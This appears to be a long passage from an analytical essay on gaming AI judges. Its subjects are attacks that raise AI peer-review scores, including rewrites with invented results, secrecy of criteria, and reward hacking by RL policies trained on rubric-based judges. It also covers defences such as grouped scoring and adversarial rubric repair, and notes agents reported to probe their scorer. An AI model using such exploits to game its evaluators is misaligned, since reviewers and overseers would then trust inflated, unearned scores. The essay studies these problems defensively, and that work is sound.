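| Study | What the attacker sees | What it may change | Attempts per paper | Average gain in rating |
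|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | One full review | The whole main text | 1 | 0.45 over all papers |
| Yang and colleagues | Several full reviews per round | Presentation, but no evidence | Up to 8 rounds | 1.21 over all papers |
| Li and colleagues | Scores only | The abstract | Usually 20 abstracts per version of the attack | 0.88 or 1.31 over successes |

An attacker therefore doesn't need a critique to raise its score, though critiques may reduce the number of attempts needed. The score-only attack uses about 120 reviews, six for each of 20 abstracts. According to Yang and colleagues, an earlier abstract-only method by Kaneko used over two thousand model calls per paper. Their attack reached a larger gain in at most eight rounds. That is consistent with text carrying more information than scores, but their attacker could also edit far more of the paper, so the comparison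 doesn't isolate the critique's effect.

The attacker also doesn't need to know exactly which judge it faces. Li and colleagues optimised abstracts for one AI reviewer and submitted them to others, including models from another company and reviewers with more detailed guidelines or none, and some of the gain carried over. An author can therefore benefit from practising on one AI judge even if the conference uses a different model with different instructions. This weakens the case for keeping those instructions private.

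### Are the rewritten papers better?

A higher score isn't evidence of gaming if the paper has improved. Authors revise their papers after peer review partly because the comments help. The AI reviewer in the laundering experiment had instructions to consider clarity, so it should rate a clearer paper higher. The rewriting model added about 178 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", for every 100 it removed. Many human reviewers would welcome that, since they often ask authors to make more careful claims.

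Baumann and colleagues answer that laundering involves no human oversight or new experiments, and that it targets the reviewer's preferences. They add that widespread laundering would make papers more alike, and the rewritten abstracts and introductions did become more similar to each other. These are good reasons to worry about the practice, but readers might still find the rewritten papers better.

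The invented results are much stronger evidence of gaming, though they come from an inspection of only five papers. The exaggerated abstracts are also hard to defend as improvements, because Li and colleagues told the model to overstate the paper's contribution, even where the paper didn't support the claims. Ratings still rose. Successful attacks also raised soundness scores. A better abstract may help a reviewer understand why a method is sound, but it doesn't change the method.

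Yang and colleagues' results are open to both readings. The researchers consider it a failure that reframing works better than polishing, since the evidence hasn't changed. But explaining what a result means, or how it differs from earlier work, is part of a scientist's job. If the original authors had missed why their result mattered, a new discussion section could make the paper more useful. It could also make a minor result sound major, and the scores look the same in both cases.

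None of the three experiments settles this by measuring true quality. Li and colleagues define acceptable edits as those that leave experts' assessment of the paper almost unchanged, and they restrict the attack to the abstract to stay within that limit. They therefore assume that the paper's merit is unchanged, which is plausible for edits to a single paragraph.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) reports gains that a second AI reviewer also found. This supports the view that revision with AI feedback improves papers if the second reviewer's biases differ from the first's. But two AI reviewers can share a bias, just as a training judge and a reference judge can, and both may just prefer the paper's new style.

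The abstracts that worked on several AI reviewers show that this can happen, assuming that rewording an abstract doesn't change the paper's merit. In the laundering experiment, Claude also rated papers higher after GPT models had rewritten them. So we should expect a second AI reviewer to confirm many gains whether or not they are real.

The ratings of the original papers also suggest that AI reviewers share some preferences. In the sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 between two human reviewers. The higher agreement could mean only that the AI reviewers are less noisy. If AI and human reviewers were measuring the same thing and differed only in noise, the correlation between an AI and a human reviewer should be about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.14}$, or 0.26. The actual correlation with a human reviewer was 0.26 for GPT-5.1 but only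 0.12 for Claude. With so few papers, that gap could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to treat the second model's approval as a substitute for a person's.

Disagreement between AI reviewers would be more informative. If a rewrite raises one model's score and leaves another's unchanged, at least part of the gain probably comes from the first model's preferences. In the laundering experiment, the GPT reviewers tended to raise their ratings more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues connect this with models' tendency to favour their own writing, but a GPT reviewer may also be better at recognising the real improvements that a GPT editor makes.

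### What blinded human reviewers could add

Experts who don't know which version of a paper they are reading could estimate the change in its true quality without relying on a model's judgment. Each expert should see only one version, as in Jane Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, because someone who sees both will start looking for differences. They should also score clarity separately from soundness and contribution. If the revised version gets higher scores from experts only on clarity, but higher scores from an AI reviewer on all three, the paper has become easier to read and the AI reviewer has given it too much credit.

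None of the human checks in these studies does this for the laundered papers. Baumann and colleagues compared the old and new versions themselves, knowing which was which. They also had GPT-5.1 review an early version of their manuscript, which it rated 8 out of 10. It listed the lack of a blinded human evaluation among the weaknesses, which I think is the most useful comment in the review.

Such a study would have to be fairly large because human reviewers disagree so much. Suppose a single expert's rating has a random error of 2 points. With one expert per version, researchers would need about 310 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.45 at the usual 5% significance level. With three experts per version, they would need about 100 papers and 600 reviews. Detecting a gain of 1.21 would take only about 43 papers with one expert per version. A small study could therefore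 fail to detect a human preference for the laundered papers even if one existed.

Blinding can also hide fabrication. An expert who reads only the rewritten paper can't know that the model invented the accuracy figures in its new section, and may reasonably give the paper a higher mark for thorough experiments. Someone else has to compare every new claim with the original results, and that person can't be blind to the changes. Similarly, when a reply cites section 4 of the returns policy, the shop's manager can judge its tone from the reply alone, but she has to open the policy to check the deadline.

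## Does keeping the criteria secret help?

If authors can raise a paper's rating by practising on published reviewer guidelines, a conference could stop publishing them. Authors would then have no wording to search for gaps and no guidelines to give a practice judge. They would have to learn from real verdicts, which take time, and the conference might notice someone who submits the same paper twenty times. Secrecy could also preserve a criterion that works only while nobody tries to meet it, such as quoting an order number.

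Cryptographers have long distrusted this kind of protection. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. After a leak, an army can change a key much faster than it can redesign its cipher. By that standard, a judge that works only while its rubric is secret is badly designed. The comparison has limits, because a good cipher withstands any amount of study, while reading a rubric almost always helps an optimiser. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is still a useful reason to ask which part of an evaluation should be the key, meaning the part that is kept secret and is easy to change.

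Criteria are also hard to keep secret. Employees can leak them, and outsiders can work them out from verdicts, as Roy and colleagues did when they reconstructed rubrics from people's preferences. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a German campaign that collected data from the public to reverse-engineer SCHUFA, a secret credit score. An outsider may not need the exact criteria. When Li and colleagues optimised abstracts for one AI reviewer, some of the gains carried over to others.

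Secrecy also makes it harder for honest people to contest a mark or learn from it. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, point to provisions in European data protection law that aim to help people understand and contest automated decisions. If the shop hid its rubric, no outsider could point out that the rubric never checks the deadline.

### How a decision-maker can allow for gaming

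In 2016, Hardt and colleagues studied *strategic classification*, a game with two moves. A decision-maker, such as a bank, publishes a rule for approving people. Those people then change their features if approval is worth the effort or expense. For example, a loan applicant might open extra credit cards, even though this doesn't improve her ability to repay.

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if someone with features $x$ passes and −1 if she fails, and let $c(x,u)$ be the cost of changing $x$ to $u$. She will present the features

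$$\Delta_f(x) = \arg\max_u \,\{f(u) - c(x,u)\}.$$

Passing instead of failing is worth 2, so she will pay up to 2 for it. If $h(x)$ is the correct decision, the rule's error rate is

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \Pr\big[h(x) \ne f(\Delta_f(x))\big].$$

Suppose applicants to a college have scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, and those who would score 6 or more without coaching are qualified. Coaching raises a score by 1 point per unit spent but teaches nothing useful, and admission is worth 2 units to each applicant. If the college publishes a threshold of 6, applicants from 4 to 6 buy coaching and get in, so 20% of its decisions are wrong. If it publishes a threshold of 8, applicants from 6 to 8 buy coaching and get in, while those below 6 would have to spend more than admission is worth. Every decision is then correct, even though all the applicants know the threshold.

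This accuracy requires qualified applicants with scores from 6 to 8 to spend an average of 1 unit each on useless coaching. It also requires the college to know what coaching costs. If some applicants can get it at half price, they can raise their scores by 4 points, and those among them who start from 4 to 6 get in again.

Cheap language models make that second problem worse. The rewrites Baumann and colleagues tested brought only modest gains, but if such cheap edits could lift any paper over any threshold, moving the threshold would achieve nothing.

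### What if applicants have to guess the rule?

Ghalme and colleagues studied a decision-maker that designs a rule for informed applicants and then hides it. Applicants see some past decisions, estimate the rule from them, and respond to their estimate $\hat f$ instead of the real rule $f$. The *price of opacity* is the resulting increase in errors:

$$\text{price of opacity} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

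The first term is the error rate when people respond to their estimate, and the second is the error rate when they know the rule. The college's results depend on both the threshold and the guess. The percentages are shares of all applicants.

| Actual threshold | What applicants believe | Unqualified who get in | Qualified who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 (published) | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
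| 6 | 6.5 | 15% | 0% |
| 8 | 8 (published) | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 7.5 | 0% | 20% |
| 8 | 8.5 | 0% | 5% |

If the threshold is 8 but applicants believe it is 7.5, those with scores from 5.5 to 7.5 buy enough coaching to reach 7.5, and those just above 7.5 buy none. All of them fail. Only 5% of applicants have scores between the two thresholds, but the wrong guess keeps out 20% of all applicants, which is half of the qualified ones.

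Ghalme and colleagues use the term *enlargement set* for the people whose result changes when the rule is secret. They prove that everyone in this set would have passed if the rule had been public, and that the price of opacity is positive whenever the set's share of the population is more than twice the public rule's error rate.

Secrecy can also reduce errors. Hiding the threshold of 6 does so in both cases in the table, because fewer unqualified applicants clear it. A college that knew its applicants would guess too low could therefore do well by hiding an unadjusted threshold. But a published threshold of 8 works just as well in this example and doesn't depend on what applicants guess. The result is mainly a reason not to raise the threshold to allow for coaching and then hide it.

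Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, a site where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could change six features, such as their available credit, after seeing some earlier decisions. Hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her real details, but the site had turned down all but one of the people she could learn from, so she changed her details unnecessarily and didn't get the loan.

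Secrecy would therefore favour people with well-informed friends. But the experiment doesn't show how many bad loans secrecy would cause, because nobody observed real borrowers responding to the rule, and the site's own risk scores served as the correct decisions.

### Revealing part of the rule

A technology company might tell job candidates that its interview will cover binary trees without giving them the questions. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of true but incomplete disclosure. In the paper's model, people start with beliefs about which rule applies, discard the rules that the disclosure excludes, and put in only as much effort as their chance of passing under the remaining rules justifies.

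Suppose the college sets its threshold at 7, but applicants think there is a 25% chance it is 7, a 25% chance it is 9.5 and a 50% chance it is 10. Nobody below 7 can get to 9.5, so they only consider whether to raise their score to 7. The numbers are adapted from an example in one of the paper's proofs.

| What the college reveals | Chance that 7 is enough | Who pays to reach 7 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
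| Nothing | 25% | Applicants from 6.5 to 7 | 5%, all qualified applicants who fail |
| The threshold isn't 10 | 50% | Applicants from 6 to 7 | None |
| The threshold is 7 | 100% | Applicants from 5 to 7 | 10%, all unqualified applicants who get in |

The partial disclosure works because qualified applicants are closer to the threshold. A 50% chance of admission is worth 1 unit to every applicant, which is enough to bring an applicant at 6 up to 7, but not an applicant at 5.5.

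A published threshold of 8 would also eliminate every error here, so the example doesn't show that partial disclosure beats the best public rule. Cohen and colleagues have another example that does. Scores run from 0 to 2, only people at 1.9 or above are qualified, and passing is worth 1 point of effort. The best public threshold is 2, but everybody above 1 can reach it, so 45% of decisions are wrong. If people are instead 90% sure that the threshold is 1.8, the unqualified never make the effort to go higher, and they fail. The qualified make the small extra effort to reach 2, and every decision is correct. But the decision-maker in this example reveals nothing that people don't already believe, and gets its perfect result by leaving a false belief uncorrected.

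Whether to reveal more depends partly on which errors matter most. Cohen and colleagues prove that publishing the full rule always minimises the share of qualified people who fail. Keeping the whole rule secret lets through no more unqualified people than publishing it, and revealing part of it sometimes lets through fewer than either. A scholarship panel that mainly wants to avoid rejecting qualified applicants should therefore publish its rule.

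These results assume a single score, a threshold no lower than the correct one, and shared beliefs that include the true rule. They also assume the decision-maker knows those beliefs, which a conference or a shop usually wouldn't.

Partial information can also harm the people who act on it. In an example from Vo and colleagues, an insurer explains a customer's car insurance premium with a simplified model that exaggerates the benefit of a safer car. She may buy one and save less than she spent. They show that any explanation that overstates the benefit of a change can mislead someone for whom the change is costly enough. As an alternative, they propose recommending one specific change and stating the result it would bring.

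For an essay, the recommendation might be "Adding an example to the second paragraph would raise your mark from 4 to 6." The applicant can decide whether the change is worth the effort without knowing the rest of the rubric. Vo and colleagues assume that people either follow the recommendation or do nothing, so their guarantee doesn't cover an applicant who uses the recommendation to guess what other changes would raise her mark. The guarantee protects the applicant but not the college, since the recommended change might raise her mark without improving the essay.

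### When the hidden rule keeps changing

A conference could change its criteria every year so that authors don't know the current ones. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study a decision-maker that judges one person at a time and can update its rule after each mistake. People know the earlier rules but not the current one. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier rules, in which each rule counts $\gamma$ times as much as the next, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

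Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$ or by $k_{\text{in}}$, depending on the situation. The first factor is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The second is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up looking the same.

That factor comes from the influence of old rules. Suppose the college has rewarded volunteering for years and switches to debating, and applicants have time for only one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, volunteering still has 53% of the weight after six rounds under the new rule, so the first seven applicants after the switch will volunteer, and the college will wrongly reject any who are qualified. The second factor arises because the college learns less from each mistake. It sees that a rejected applicant volunteered, but not what else she could have done, so it can't tell which rule would have suited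 her.

This is a worst-case result, and it assumes that people know every past rule, that the decision-maker doesn't randomise, and that some available rule would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it. So a typical conference that hides its criteria won't necessarily make ten times as many mistakes. But frequently changing a hidden rule is riskier than it sounds, because honest authors will also be working from the old one.

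Even so, the three results probably understate the case for publishing the criteria. They all rest on the assumption that effort only improves appearances, but an applicant who learns that essays need concrete examples might write a better essay.

### Can a developer hide a rubric from a policy?

Hiding the wording of the criteria is a weak defence against a training algorithm, which gets far more verdicts to learn from than any applicant does. Mahmoud and colleagues did not show their policies the rubrics, and Xuekang Wang and colleagues did not disclose the planted biases to theirs, yet most of the policies learned to exploit their judges.

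A developer can instead give the judge information that changes with every question. The research-plan experiment by Goel and colleagues did this with reference solutions. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues built a larger version at Los Alamos National Laboratory from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A language model turned the documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question and wrote 32 answers. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage and the rubric.

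A policy trained this way can learn general habits that earn marks, such as using precise terms and mentioning limitations. But learning what earned marks on one question gives it limited help with the next, because it can't learn the contents of a passage it has never seen. The judge can also check a claim against the passage instead of relying on how plausible it sounds.

On questions not used in training, the policy's score rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on answers from the same documents reached only 41.8%. The policy's accuracy also rose on outside tests, by 8 to 9 percentage points on two versions of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and by 1 to 3 points on two maths tests. The untrained model had scored about 25% on GPQA, the same as guessing among four options, so some of that gain may come from handling the test's format better.

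The outside tests are the best evidence of real improvement, because the same judge scored the answers during training and on the new questions. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the rise to 71.7% doesn't rule out reward hacking, and they report only one training run. The judge's instructions listed expected keywords for each criterion, so a policy could learn to fill its answers with likely technical terms. A lenient judge might give those answers credit even with the passage in view. Grading the same answers with a judge from another company would test how much of the gain depends on the original judge.

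### Is the answer the secret worth keeping?

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) measured what an official answer contributes to a rubric. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to twelve questions from Taiwanese national exams. They graded the same answers with the full rubric, with the official answer but no criteria, and with neither. Lin measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, where 1 means the choice of judge makes no difference.

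| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made almost no difference. Removing the official answer as well made the judges less reliable and more generous, raising scores by about 7% of full marks. The judges also had more trouble telling good answers from bad ones, except where they could work out the answer themselves. The differences between the six writers' scores stayed as large as before on one maths question, but shrank to about a third of their previous size on questions that needed the official answer.

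The test was small, and no human marked the answers. Three of the twelve questions were essays without an official answer, and on those the judges gave all six writers nearly the same marks, whatever guidance they had. The test shows that an official answer makes grading consistent, but not that it prevents gaming, because the writers were trying to answer the questions rather than fool a judge. A judge with the official answer might still credit a vague reply that seems to imply it, as the judges in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues often did with specific criteria.

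Still, the answer makes a better key, in Kerckhoffs's sense, than the criteria do. If an examiner announces that marks depend on the correct boiling point and a valid derivation, students still have to work out both. If the announcement gives the boiling point, they can copy it.

Rubrics for a single question often combine the criterion with the answer, as in "States the 30-day limit for electronics." This helps explain why Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model did so well with the rubric in its instructions. A developer could publish the general part of such a rubric ("states the correct limit for the product") and give the specific part only to the judge. An outsider could then contest the general part, and a candidate could prepare for it.

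If an answer key leaks, an examiner can replace it by writing new questions, whereas new criteria would change what the exam measures. But an answer key works only for questions with a known answer, and there is none for a new paper submitted to a conference or a college applicant's essay about a storm. Keeping the criteria secret in these cases would help only until people had seen enough verdicts to infer them, and would deprive people of useful feedback in the meantime.

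A capable AI agent may also look for what its developer has hidden. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the OpenAI agents involved in a hacking incident that July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their scorer worked.

The shop doesn't need to hide its returns rule, since customers can already read it and the chatbot needs it to answer them. The judge must have the rule too and check each deadline against it. But the shop should keep its test questions secret from the firm that supplies the chatbot. Otherwise, the firm could store a correct reply to each one, and the chatbot may still answer incorrectly when a customer asks something else.

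## What makes known criteria harder to exploit?

Keeping test questions secret doesn't protect the shop's rubric, because the firm can infer its criteria from verdicts. The rubric therefore has to work even when replies are optimised to meet its criteria. The rubric can fail because the judge credits something that isn't in the reply, or because no criterion covers what matters. A reply can also fail the most important criterion and make up the marks on easier ones. This is called *compensation*, and the shop can reduce it without rewording its criteria.

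### When easy marks outweigh the one that matters

Suppose the rubric gives 5 points for the correct returns deadline, 2 each for mentioning the receipt, explaining how to send the product back and saying when the refund will arrive, and 1 for thanking the customer. A reply with the wrong deadline and all four minor items scores 7/12, while a reply with only the right deadline scores 5/12. The reply that could make the customer miss her refund gets the higher score, even though the rubric covers the deadline and the judge made no mistake.

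The shop could raise the weight of the deadline to 8, so that the terse reply would score 8/15 and the wrong one 7/15. But a chatbot that rarely gets the deadline right could still raise its score by adding minor items to wrong replies. A stricter rule would give a reply with the wrong deadline a score of 0, while the terse reply would still score 5/12 under the original weights.

That condition can leave a training algorithm with little signal. If the policy gets the deadline right in 5% of its replies, a group of eight replies has a 66% chance of containing no correct one. All eight then score 0, and GRPO gets no training signal from the question.

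The condition also increases the gain from fooling the judge about the deadline. When points add up, a judge that mistakes the wrong deadline for the right one raises the long reply's score from 7/12 to 12/12. With the condition, the same mistake raises it from 0 to 12/12. The shop therefore needs to make sure the judge checks this item well, by giving it the returns rule and perhaps using a stronger model.

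### Scoring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a milder rule called ProRubric, mainly on medical questions. Before training, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups. For an urgent medical question, the groups might cover ruling out dangerous causes, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, such as "fails if the answer delays urgent care".

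A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it and the failure clause doesn't apply. Leaving out the failure clauses, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

$I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight. $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise, so failing a single criterion makes the product 0. In practice, the judge reads each group's description and returns one verdict for the group.

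The shop could put the deadline and the receipt in one group, worth 7 points, and the other three items in a second group, worth 5.

| Reply | Points added up | Deadline required for any credit | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline, all minor items | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
| Right deadline only | 5/12 | 5/12 | 0 |
| Right deadline and receipt | 7/12 | 7/12 | 7/12 |
| Everything | 12/12 | 12/12 | 12/12 |

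With two groups, a correct reply that mentions the receipt beats the wrong reply, but the terse correct reply now loses to the wrong one. The result depends on how the shop forms the groups. If the deadline had a group to itself, the wrong reply could still earn the other 7 points, more than the 5 for the deadline. Grouping helps when the critical criterion shares a group with easy ones, because a reply that misses the critical criterion then earns nothing for the easy ones in that group.

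Suppose the chatbot gets the deadline right in 10% of its replies and mentions the receipt in 90%, and the two are independent. When points add up, the expected reward rises by 0.42 per unit increase in the probability of a correct deadline and by 0.17 per unit increase for the receipt. With the two groups, these rates are 0.53 and 0.06, so mentioning the receipt more often adds very little reward until the chatbot gets the deadline right more often.

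### Does the grouping cause the improvement?

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps and measured two things on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria written for each question. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that weren't used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that didn't supply the training reward, judged both. Each score for a trained model is an average over three runs.

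| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Points added up, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
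| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Training on the sum of the points raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The resulting policy answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. The policy trained with ProRubric wrote about half as much and met both.

Grouping the original criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the drop in appropriateness. A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed the drop, so length alone doesn't explain it. A new scoring scheme didn't help either, even though it tripled the weight of critical criteria, left out formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests.

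A strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem necessary, however. ProRubric did no better than a judge that read the whole original checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, and partial credit for each group worked about as well. None of these methods rewards each criterion separately. With a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sets of answers got identical rewards, which is probably why coverage was lower.

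The researchers also examined the incentives before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and regrading them. Under additive scoring, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, compared with 2.2 under ProRubric. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points under additive scoring and lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. But deleting the key advice lowered it by only 2.2 points even under ProRubric. A developer can run this check on any rubric with some extra grading.

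ProRubric still left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model. It adds up its groups' scores, so a policy can still gain by writing more, and the trained policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training. In a repeat of the training runs, appropriateness with ProRubric was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 after 300. Without ProRubric, it fell to 35.9 by step 50 and ended at 23.8, so grouping made the decline slower and smaller.

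Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to what their rubrics left out. Both explanations seem partly right. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric: the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Appropriateness then rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with added points and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The new criterion covers nearly the same qualities as the physician criteria, so these gains are only weak evidence about qualities nobody thought to include.

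Optimising less worked better than improving the reward, at least on this test. Ordinary fine-tuning on existing answers, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 for appropriateness and roughly matched ProRubric on coverage. Picking the best of six optimises against a rubric much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning does, though the quality of the original answers probably mattered too. Fine-tuning also lowered the score on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, compared with 0.1 for ProRubric.

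A KL penalty can be combined with grouping. When points were summed, a penalty strong enough to bring appropriateness to 49.3 left coverage at 28.4, not far above the untrained model's. ProRubric with a weaker penalty reached 48.0 on appropriateness and kept coverage at 30.5.

The benefit of grouping varied by subject. In science, scoring by adding up points lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a more general scale. ProRubric recovered 7.5 of those points, but grouping the original criteria or giving one overall score recovered at most 3.2. In writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points even with simple addition, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

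All these scores come from language models. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also rated the grouped versions above the one that adds up points, but it rated the version that groups the original criteria slightly above ProRubric. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. So grouping is probably better than adding up points, but it isn't clear that ProRubric improved the model's answers overall.

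### Editing criteria after they fail

Grouping can't help if the judge credits a false claim. The chatbot firm might falsely write "Under section 4 of our returns policy, you have 60 days". A judge using the criterion "a deadline supported by a source" could give this full marks. The shop could change the criterion to "States the deadline in the shop's returns rule. Do not reward a section number by itself. Give at most 2 out of 10 if the deadline differs from the rule."

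Roy and colleagues automated this kind of repair. For each criterion, they collected examples of correct and incorrect verdicts, including attacks that had fooled the judge. A language model then proposed edits from a fixed list of seven types. An edit could cap the score, tell the judge what not to reward, or say when the criterion applies. It could also add a warning about a known trick, replace an abstract term with something observable, or split a criterion that covers several things. The seventh type addresses compensation by limiting the total score unless a prerequisite is met.

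A language model could keep adding exceptions until nobody can follow the rubric, so Roy and colleagues limited each criterion to 150 words and two warnings against gaming. They tested each edit on held-out examples and accepted it only if it lowered the verified fool rate, which is the share of attacks that score well by exploiting the criterion. They also limited how far an edit could reduce reliability, including agreement among judges.

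| Version of the rubrics | Verified fool rate | Agreement among judges ($\alpha$) | Human preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4% | 0.531 | 65.0% |
| Edited, no loss of reliability allowed in development | 36.0% | 0.519 | 64.9% |
| Edited for the lowest fool rate | 29.9% | 0.488 | 64.8% |

The stricter rubrics prevent more than a fifth of the attacks that had succeeded, with only a small drop in agreement. The fool rate fell on all four preference datasets, by 6.5 to 15.9 percentage points, but more than a third of attacks still succeed. The stricter rubrics also have 18 criteria instead of 20, so some of the improvement may come from removing two weak criteria.

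The drop is more convincing if the attacker wrote new answers after reading the edited criteria, because rejecting old attacks shows only that an edit fixed known problems. Roy and colleagues describe the acceptance test as a measurement on held-out samples, which leaves open whether the attacker had a chance to respond to each edit. They leave training a policy on the edited rubrics to future work.

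The method suits a rubric that a developer will reuse, since it requires 500 attacks on each criterion. Running so many would be expensive for training data in which every question has its own rubric.

### Attacking a rubric before training starts

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less resource-intensive loop for rubrics that cover a single question. One language model reads the rubric and writes an answer that should pass every criterion but has a serious fault. If the judge gives the answer full marks, another model checks that the fault is real and that it makes the answer substantially worse.

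A repair model then revises the rubric. The loop keeps the revision only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model finds that the valid criteria are still intact. The attacker tries again with the new rubric and a record of earlier attempts. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

In one example, the rubric for the question "What is the capital of France?" checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the additional claim.

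The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers by checking whether the better answer got the higher score. On average, it did 70.1% of the time with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question, 77.1% with RubricArmor's, and 74.0% with the best competing method.

Accuracy improved more when the attacker wrote an actual bad answer. It rose to only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible faults, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed the rubric without trying to include a fault. Longer checklists don't explain the gain, since the rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average in one group of tests.

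These tests used ordinary answers, so they measure the quality of a rubric more than its resistance to attack. Haocheng Yang and colleagues therefore trained three small policies on rubrics for 2,000 questions and had GPT-4.1 judge the results. RubricArmor gave the best score in 13 of 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, the smallest policy's length-corrected win rate rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with RubricArmor and to 18.2% with directly written rubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the two win rates were much closer, at 42.4% and 41.7%.

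The researchers call this indirect evidence that RubricArmor reduces reward hacking. The length correction rules out one common trick, winning with longer answers, but win rates for finished policies don't show whether the training score and true quality diverged during training.

The loop also does little to stop a reply from compensating for one failed criterion by meeting others. Each criterion has equal weight, and a revision only needs to stop the bad answer from getting full marks. If the shop's rubric had five criteria, a reply that failed only the deadline criterion would score 0.8, while one that met only that criterion and two others would score 0.6. The repaired rubric would penalize the wrong deadline but still give that reply the higher score.

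A rubric that comes out of the loop isn't necessarily safe from the attacker. Three rounds without an accepted revision may mean that the attacks failed or that the repairs failed. The model that checks for real faults can make mistakes that end up in the rubric. A full round has six steps, so seven rounds on 2,000 questions could take 84,000 model calls, or more if the judge grades each criterion separately.

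### Randomly dropping criteria during training

A policy can learn a trick more easily if the same criterion rewards it at every step. To make this harder, *Rubric Dropout*, the source of the earlier two-judge comparison, tests randomly removing some of a question's criteria at each training step and calculating the reward from the rest, keeping at least three. All answers to the same question must lose the same criteria. Otherwise, one answer could beat another just because the criterion it failed was missing from its score.

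The method needs no extra judge calls. Minglai Yang and colleagues compared training without dropout to training with about 30% or 50% of the criteria removed. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for policies of three sizes, averaged over steps 400 to 600. It also shows the best score at any step without dropout.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Best step, no dropout |
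|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

In every row, at least one dropout setting beat ordinary training, but dropout slowed the decline without stopping it. The largest policy's science score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. The best step of ordinary training also beat the late average with dropout in every row, so stopping at the right time would have helped more. Dropout is still useful to a developer who can't afford the reference judge needed to find that time.

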